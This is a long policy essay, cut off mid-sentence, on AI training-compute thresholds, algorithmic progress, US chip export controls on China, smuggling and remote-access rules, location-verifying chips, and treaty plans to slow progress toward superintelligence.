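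### What Anthropic disclosed

Labs usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have had to estimate it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan added that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, but that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

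Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that some models used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training. A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had assumed in his arguments about regulation that leading models take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

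Sacks and Kaplan could both be right, because "most" models need not include the largest ones. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, made this point in reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. He thinks Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models probably took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A good Claude model has been below that line before. By March 2025, Anthropic had told Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Mollick reported this in an update to an article, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog.

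A developer with 10²⁶ FLOP could not necessarily build a leading model now. The figure does not include the experiments Anthropic's researchers ran to find their methods, and those methods are mostly secret. Nesov also suspects that one of the models under the line learned partly from a larger one. If so, a developer without the larger model could not repeat the result with the same amount of compute. The disclosure does show that, once the methods leak, building a leading model might take less compute than most people had assumed.

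### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act puts additional duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, as does California's SB 53.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more and more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from a similar forecast that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

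Better methods let equally capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. A model that needed exactly 10²⁶ FLOP to train when Biden signed his order could be matched three years later with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if efficiency grew threefold a year, or 4.6 × 10²³ if it grew sixfold. Both figures are below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, makes three criticisms of how these rules count compute. One is that some compute improves a model much more than other compute. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training used 90 to 99 per cent of the total compute, so the total was a reasonable guide to a model's ability. Training models to reason has changed this. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10 to 71 per cent on a difficult mathematics competition after extra training that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Under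 a rule that adds the two stages together, this counts as a 20 per cent increase in compute.

Labs also use compute in ways that the rules often ignore. When a small model learns from a large one, regulators typically count only the compute used to train the small model, although most of what it learned depended on the large one. They also leave out *reward models*, which grade another model's answers during training. The EU counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, but Biden's order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data took the equivalent of about a quarter of the pre-training budget.

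Epoch AI's remaining criticism is about what happens after training. A model with a web browser and a place to run code can do much more than the same model without them. Claude Code, for example, makes Claude far better at programming by giving it tools, and this improvement does not show up in any measure of training compute.

Thresholds are still useful. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, an auditor can check the amount afterwards, and the measure means about the same at every company. It is hard to think of another measure with all these advantages. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an early defence of the idea, already recommended updating thresholds over time and combining them with other measures. Epoch AI also thinks thresholds can help identify which models to examine, but not how dangerous a model is.

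Even for that purpose, 10²⁶ now looks too high, since it would miss most of this year's Claude models. McCandlish says that relying on it also left the break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes its training is more efficient. Sacks objects that such a low threshold would burden smaller companies and so help the richest labs. Restricting the rule to large developers answers part of that objection, but it also exempts a small company with an unusually good method.

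If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the formula implies that lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ makes up for about 1.3 years of progress. After that, regulators would have to lower it again.

A different approach is to measure the model instead of the chips. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pre-training. Better algorithms and data reduce loss even if compute stays the same, so developers could not escape such a limit by becoming more efficient. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but warned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. One is that loss ignores all later training, so the limit would not have covered R1-Zero's improvement.

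### Whether chips limit the search for better algorithms

Chip controls might slow the algorithmic progress that undermines them, because labs also need chips for their experiments. The times in the table are based on a fixed rate of progress, so they would be too short if controls slowed it.

Some ideas also work well only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP and adding later improvements gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the Transformer and from Chinchilla, a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the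 amount of data it learns from.

If that is right, some of the gains that seem to come from a steady flow of new ideas come from two old ideas whose benefits have grown. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the gains would have been far smaller if training runs had not grown. The smuggler with 500 chips would also get less out of a published algorithm than a large lab does, because the smuggler's runs are smaller.

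The evidence for this is thin, however. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the extrapolation covers another five orders of magnitude. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to the sceptical post, lists many newer methods in recent DeepSeek and Moonshot models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Nobody outside the labs knows whether those methods also depend on scale.

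Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the effect exists but thinks it is small. A software intelligence explosion would happen if AI systems that do AI research improved themselves very quickly without extra chips. Davidson guesses that labs measure progress by comparing each new model with the previous one. If so, only the growth in compute between those two models can inflate the result, rather than a decade of growth.

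In one of Davidson's made-up examples, a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the lab reports about a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. If it had tested the new methods with only the 2025 amount of compute, it might have found a 2.5-fold gain. At 2.5-fold a year, the compute needed to match a given model still falls about tenfold in two and a half years.

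#### Research compute at Anthropic

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In November, it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

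The estimate of the pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the tests, and it drops to 1.4-fold when METR includes models from other labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. The compute that trains a finished model is only part of what a lab uses, and the rest includes its experiments. Tadepalli borrows a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

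software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI makes research labour four times as productive and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.1-fold. But researchers with four times as many ideas want to run four times as many experiments, and the company has a strong incentive to give them the chips. If it does, the speed-up is 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4-fold. The extra compute then gets 45 per cent of the credit, and METR's 80 per cent splits into 44 per cent for AI and 36 per cent for the extra chips.

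The assumption that extra chips cost no more than the previous ones is a weak point. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports that Tadepalli concedes this is probably false. Anthropic has to buy the chips or take them from training and paying customers. For AI to be credited with the full 80 per cent, the cost of extra compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling. That is steep, though perhaps not absurd while memory is so scarce.

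The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a control could slow progress. If a government cut a lab's research compute tenfold and its labour stayed the same, progress would continue at 0.1^0.45, or about 35 per cent, of its earlier speed. If progress is measured in orders of magnitude, an efficiency gain of tenfold a year would drop to about 2.3-fold, and a tenfold reduction in the chips needed would take 2.8 years instead of one. That delay would be worthwhile, but if AI then made research labour 6.6 times as productive, the lab would return to its old speed with a tenth of the chips.

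All of this depends on the formula's assumption that the elasticity of substitution is one. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates are 2.58 and about zero. Compared with an elasticity of one, the cut would have less effect at 2.58 and much more near zero.

Whitfill and other colleagues have also modelled what happens to AI if compute grows more slowly. In their model, spending on compute drives algorithmic progress, so if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. This result would strengthen the case for chip controls, but it depends on the assumption that AI can't speed up research without more chips, which is what people disagree about.

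#### How much compute past innovations needed

Barnett's earlier paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), supports the opposite conclusion. It lists 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute each one took to develop. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2. On these figures, many of the innovations could have been developed even under a very strict cap on research compute, and the smuggler's 500 chips would be enough for substantial research.

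Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a couple of ideas accounted for most of the gains, so the effect of a cap depends on which ideas it would have stopped. The Chinchilla finding, for example, took a series of very large training runs, and the mistake it corrected hardly mattered until models were large. A cap might have blocked that discovery while leaving dozens of minor improvements untouched. But people developed these methods when compute was plentiful and had little reason to economise, so some of the methods that used a lot of compute might have been possible with less.

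The smuggler can use what leading labs discover, so even strict limits on everyone else's chips can't slow the growth in efficiency much. To slow it, a government has to limit those labs' research, which means limiting how companies use chips they lawfully own.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a direct cap of 15 per cent on the share of its compute that an AI company can use for research into greater capabilities. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, and auditors would check the figures. In their example, a company that uses 64 per cent of its compute for this research moves most of that compute to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay very rapid AI self-improvement by a year. Like most such estimates, this one depends on how easily labour can replace experiments.

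### Evidence that would settle the question

Davidson suggests that labs use what they already have to train a model with this year's methods but last year's compute, then compare it with last year's model. Labs could repeat the test at much smaller scales, such as 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP, to learn how much the new methods would help smugglers and small developers. If the methods helped small runs as much as large ones, a control that relied on training being expensive would last only for the years shown in the table. If most of the gain disappeared at small scales, small clusters would remain much less dangerous than the headline rates imply.

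That test would not show how much compute the research itself needs. To estimate that, outsiders would need to see how a lab's research compute and rate of progress changed together over time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. A few years of figures from several labs might make it possible to separate the effects of chips and AI assistance, which can't be done from one snapshot.

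Even then, the labs progressing fastest will tend to buy the most chips, so it will be hard to tell cause from effect. The 1995 methamphetamine shutdown was informative because supply fell suddenly for a reason unrelated to demand. The nearest equivalent for AI is the experience of Chinese developers since the United States began restricting their access to chips, although they have still been able to learn from American research.

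## What US chip export controls have shown

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022, in by far the largest attempt to control an input to AI. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, describes the long-run goal as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can use to develop and deploy frontier models. Given that goal, the controls can succeed by delaying this work or limiting its scale, even if Chinese engineers read every paper that American labs publish.

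### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export licensing, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered a chip only if the chip was fast and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100 but had slower connections, and sold it to Chinese customers legally. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test. It now judges chips mainly by *total processing performance* (TPP):

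TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by bit length, is about 16,000. The main limit is 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of less than 2,400 and was legal to sell there. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running models.

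In December 2024 the bureau targeted China's own chip production by restricting sales of high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea. The Federal Register's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) bases the restriction on a US claim of authority over some goods made abroad with American technology.

The Biden administration's last major step was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025. It would have set up licensing for chips worldwide and for the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

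Policy on sales to China changed direction twice in 2025. In April the administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the administration told Nvidia it would grant the licences. In December President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20.

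In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for export licences with case-by-case review. The rule lets a seller ship to China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American users. Chinese buyers must also screen out unauthorised remote users.

After that, the Chinese government restricted imports of the chips to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive said that shipments had stopped, without saying why. About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong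 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

The H200s that Beijing was holding back amount to 600,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), because an H200 has the same computing speed as an H100. Epoch AI estimates that companies sold China about 2 million H100e between 2022 and the end of 2025. Beijing was holding back the equivalent of 30 per cent of that total while Chinese companies were short of chips.

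### Smuggled chips

Nobody knows how many restricted chips reach China illegally. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI's later figures imply that the world had about 8 million H100e at the end of that year, which would make the median close to 2 per cent of the total. That is more than the one per cent that worried Barnett, though the smuggled chips presumably end up with many buyers.

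Court cases give a firmer but much lower figure. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes cases that American prosecutors filed against eleven people between November 2025 and October 2026. Two have pleaded guilty. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $974 million would buy about 32,000 chips. In each case a supplier sold the hardware legally in the United States, and resellers and middlemen then concealed where it was going. The front companies included one in Tampa that called itself a realtor.

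California's ammunition checks have the same weakness, since a buyer who passes can supply a friend who would fail. Nvidia and its distributors can control the first sale, but premise 3 holds only if someone also controls the supply afterward.

One company could add greatly to these totals. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), Megaspeed, a data centre company, reportedly made $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. If a quarter of the chips by value did, they would be worth three times as much as the four cases together. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the company is in Singapore and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025.

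In December 2026 a federal indictment accused the head of a Chinese electronics company of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China (CBS News, *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*). *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell 2026) values the alleged scheme at billions of dollars. No court has tested these allegations, but if they are right, the earlier cases caught only a small part of the trade.

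### Rented chips

Renting chips abroad is also much easier for Chinese companies than smuggling them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a company could rent time on a leading Nvidia chip in another country even if it could not legally buy one. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, says that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies this kind of remote access.

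When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the diffusion framework, it also became unclear whether the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence to buy chips outright. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces that requirement to November 2023. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) says that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's newest chips without licences, but that Trump officials dispute whether the gap existed. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that the requirement predated the framework and had never lapsed. The guidance settled the legal question but did not establish how many chips the subsidiaries had bought.

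The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented access to chips. An exporter now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, so the control still applies after the chips are sold. Data centres that already had these customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

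Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as a total TPP of 12,000,000. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold is strict enough to limit large training runs. It is much looser for running models, since the same computing power could handle about 630 coding sessions with K3 at once at the rate imec measured.

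A Chinese lab could also rent a little less than the limit from each of a hundred data centres and have about 70,000 H100s in total. The rule adds data centres together if they are networked to work as a unit, which makes it hard to use all hundred for one training run. But separate experiments don't need such links, and going by Barnett's study of past innovations, 700 H100s at a time would be plenty for a lot of research.

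How well the rule works also depends on how carefully data centres check their customers. The bureau requires "robust due diligence" on who owns those customers, and says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion. It is too early to tell whether Chinese companies have lost much access.

### What China makes for itself

Chinese companies can also replace American chips with their own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei designed about 6 per cent of the AI computing power sold in 2025, or around 700,000 H100e if worldwide sales were about 12 million H100e. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, which would be about 160,000 H100e.

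Part of the difference may have come from Taiwan. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million logic dies for Huawei. That is enough for about a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use two dies each. If so, many of the "Chinese" chips sold in 2025 relied on evasion of the controls rather than on a Chinese substitute for TSMC's dies. The November 2026 rule also narrows this route by making it harder for designers in certain countries to have advanced chips made elsewhere.

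Huawei's Ascend 910C does about 80 per cent as many 16-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100. By the time Huawei was selling it in large numbers, Nvidia had moved on to chips about 2.4 times as fast as the H100, or three times as fast as the 910C. Huawei makes up for this by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them and has more total computing power than Nvidia's 72-chip rack, but it uses about four times the electricity. That is a reasonable trade for a country with plenty of generating capacity, which therefore needs better chips less than the performance gap suggests.

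Making enough chips is harder. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, so SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, uses an older kind of lithography and has to expose the finest layers several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. The official target was to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. On either date, the lithography controls would have kept China from making chips with EUV for about a decade after 2019, when the Dutch government first held back the machines.

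Memory may be the tighter limit in the meantime. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, could produce about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. A 910C needs eight, so

2 million ÷ 8 = 250,000 chips,

or about 200,000 H100e. Huawei had a stockpile from before the December 2024 restrictions and has announced memory of its own, so its real output may be higher. If the forecast was anywhere near right, though, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong had as much computing power as three years of chips made with CXMT's memory.

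That suggests Beijing gives up a lot by holding them back, but doing so guarantees customers for Huawei and CXMT. In the model by Clayton and colleagues, countries that expect to lose an input start making it at home, and China seems to be doing so even while the input is available. The American controls probably strengthened that policy without creating it, because the Chinese government set up a large state fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the first rule.

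### DeepSeek's models and what came after

The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. DeepSeek said that V3's final training run used 2,048 H800s and cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed.

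The H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them, so DeepSeek's success mostly showed a flaw in the first rule. The bureau had restricted the speed of connections between chips. DeepSeek's engineers compensated for the slower connections by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, which kept the rest from waiting for data. Like K3, V3 also uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Training V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of 10²⁶.

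This illustrates the product rule, since better methods made up for worse hardware. But chips still mattered to DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. The technical report for DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less training compute than the leading closed models.

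Other Chinese developers describe a similar shortage. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while American labs could devote far more to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20 per cent at most. Lin was describing a shortage of compute for experiments, which the formula that Tadepalli borrowed suggests would slow research, although developers who want more chips have a reason to complain about shortages.

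### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. In 2026 the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed models.

The difference in chips is much larger. The United States got 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022, and China got 10 per cent, so the ratio is about 7 to 1. Suppose that developers in each country trained their best models with compute in that proportion. The earlier formula then gives the time that better algorithms would need to close the gap:

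| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to make up a 7.2-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 22 months |
| 6-fold | 13 months |
| 16-fold | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 6 months |

A lag of four to seven months fits only the highest rates, which are for catching up with an existing model. Chinese labs have mostly been doing exactly that, which makes the fit less surprising. They can read American papers and, if Anthropic's accusations are right, train on millions of answers from its models. They can also use rented chips that are counted as sales to Singapore or Malaysia. And a lab doesn't need a fixed share of its country's chips to train one good model. Most of this year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which China's 2 million H100e could supply in under two days.

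The shortage matters more when a company runs a model for many users. At imec's rate, running a million K3 coding sessions at once takes about 1.2 million H100e. If they did nothing else, China's chips at the end of 2025 could have run about 1.7 million sessions at once, and American chips about 12 million. The controls seem to have limited how much AI China can use more than how good its best models are, which fits Lin's remark about serving customers.

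Even that conclusion is uncertain, because nobody can observe what China would have done with free access to chips. Chinese companies might have bought several times as many and caught up with the American labs. Or they might have relied on Nvidia's chips, spent less on efficient methods and ended up about where they are now. A lag of a few months is consistent with both possibilities.

The chip rules tightened in steps, unlike the methamphetamine shutdown of 1995, and a new legal chip followed each of the first two steps. Companies could see the next restriction coming and stock up, and the US government later offered China chips much faster than the ones it had banned. If Beijing keeps refusing H200s while rented chips abroad also become scarce, researchers may learn more from the next year or two than from the first four years, though they would still have to separate the effects of the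 American restrictions from those of the Chinese ones.

### What the controls cost other people

Premise 5 is that lawful users can bear the burden, and the most obvious loser is Nvidia. Besides the $4.5 billion charge, it expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales in the following quarter. Opponents of the controls argue that this money would have paid for American research and now helps Huawei grow. That argument is weaker while memory and TSMC's capacity are short, because Nvidia can sell other customers most of the chips it doesn't send to China. The January 2026 rule is based on the same assumption, since it requires sellers to show that exports to China will not use factory capacity needed for American customers.

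The controls also hurt some people who have nothing to do with China's AI industry. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips from there. Hardly any of the roughly 600 million people in those countries are smugglers. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the seller files reports, so an American cloud company can fill a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian university that wants the same chips has to apply for one.

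The bureau did exempt one large group of lawful uses. Data centres may still supply Chinese companies with compute for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products and videos people see online. This spares ordinary shopping sites, but the same chips can also train language models, and only the data centre would be in a position to notice if a customer switched from one use to the other.

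China has inputs of its own to withhold. It dominates the processing of *rare earths*, a group of metals used in strong magnets and other products. In April 2025, during a dispute about tariffs, it required export licences for seven of them, and Ford ran out of magnets and had to close a Chicago car plant for a week. In September the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses in which they hold a stake of at least 50%. Within two weeks, China announced much wider controls on rare earths, including case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips.

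The two governments then agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. In effect, China used its control of one chokepoint to loosen American control of another. The burden of chip controls can therefore fall on a car worker in Chicago, and a government that can't bear it may have to give up part of the controls. As with gallium, other countries could build their own processing plants, but they couldn't finish them before the suspension ends in January.

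Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, raises a broader objection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), arguing that people will find illicit ways to move goods as desirable as AI chips. The prosecutions since then support his argument. High prices make smuggling more profitable, as they did with drug precursors, and the present shortage keeps chip prices high.

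But smuggling is a weaker objection to a scale limit than to a ban. Chinese companies that have to buy through front companies pay more and get less support, and they can't easily build the largest clusters in secret. Ball writes that AI governance should aim for "a modicum of order", not absolute control. By that standard, controls that leave China with a seventh of America's compute have achieved something, even if thousands of chips get through. He also expects the cost of any given AI ability to fall about tenfold within a year, which is a harder objection to answer because the drop would help smugglers too.

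### Chips that report where they are

Much of the burden on lawful buyers arises because the bureau can't see where a chip goes after it's sold. It restricts Malaysia as a whole because it can't tell an honest Malaysian buyer from a dishonest one. As Ansari points out, export controls depend on officials being able to detect diversion through third countries and check how buyers use their chips, but the controls don't give them either ability. Functions built into the chips might let officials do both.

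The simplest is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The method can fail if someone extracts the chip's key and puts it in another machine near the server, or stops the chip from replying. Officials can treat a missing reply only as a reason to inspect.

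Location checks would help most with the kind of resale in the four federal cases, and might then let the bureau drop its licence requirement for honest buyers in places like Brazil. They would do nothing about rented chips, because a chip in Malaysia that a company in Shanghai rents is still in Malaysia and would pass every check.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips within six months of becoming law, and members of the House introduced a matching bill. In January 2026 the House passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the Commerce Department clear authority over rented chips. In November the department went ahead with a rule under a 2018 law instead, relying on sellers and data centres to check their customers. Nvidia has developed location software that data centres can choose to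 install. It can help owners find missing chips, but it isn't useful for catching an owner who is involved in smuggling them.

The main security objection is that any feature that lets a government check or disable a chip might let a hacker do the same. Nvidia made this argument in August 2025 against building remote "kill switches" into its chips. It also had a commercial reason to worry, because Chinese regulators had just summoned the company to explain whether the H20 contained a back door. A location check is much less intrusive than a kill switch, since the chip only responds to a location query. But a foreign buyer who doesn't trust that this is all it does may prefer Huawei's chips.

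Checks on what a chip is doing raise harder privacy questions. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would do the checking, how they would protect what they collect, and whether companies would cooperate. They cite Apple's 2016 fight with the FBI over access to a dead gunman's iPhone, which the courts never settled because the FBI hired someone else to break in. They suggest limiting the chip's reports to a few facts, such as whether a training run has passed a compute threshold, or to snapshots of the model's weights. Reporting a few facts seems reasonable, but a snapshot of the weights is a copy of the company's most valuable asset.

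Bernabei and colleagues concluded that the obstacle to regulating compute is political, not technical. Two years later, Ansari assessed 20 possible functions from an engineer's point of view and found that this is true only of the simpler ones. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. The software was right 95 per cent of the time across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work.

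A meter that counts a chip's operations and can't be tampered with is much further off. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software can get at them. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which would permit only a licensed amount of computation. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take

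10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. The space is therefore affordable, but no working prototype exists. Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed case between the AI chip and everything it communicates with. That is easier to protect, but it might slow the chip down, and an attacker would have only one thing to defeat.

Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop such functions, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have about 200 million H100e by the time the first metered chips could go on sale, four times today's total. None of those chips would have a meter, and many would keep working for years.

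## Two treaty plans: publish AI research or restrict it

US export controls limit who can buy chips, but they do little to limit what people learn from American research. Under a treaty, the United States and China could go further by jointly tracking nearly all the world's AI chips and inspecting how they are used. The two governments would still have to decide what to do about algorithms. One detailed plan would publish almost all AI research, and another would make much of it illegal.

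Both plans aim to delay *superintelligence*, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, for fear that it could kill everyone if companies build it soon. Readers who don't share that fear will find both plans far too burdensome. The plans are still useful here because writing them required working out in detail whether controlling chips is enough when algorithms can spread.

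### What Plan A publishes and what it locks away

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story about a policy it recommends and calls Plan A. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments trace existing chips, control the supply of new ones and put nearly all of them in data centres that both sides' auditors can inspect.

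The group calls its research policy "total research transparency". Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, anyone could read the leading labs' code, algorithms and experiment records, and rent chips in the same data centres to run experiments on the newest models. The weights and some of the training data and settings would stay secret. Even the labs' own researchers could not look at the weights directly.

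An upload limit helps to protect them. Everything that leaves a research data centre for the outside world shares a connection of about one megabyte a second, and a copy of it goes on the public internet. K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so a thief with the whole connection would need

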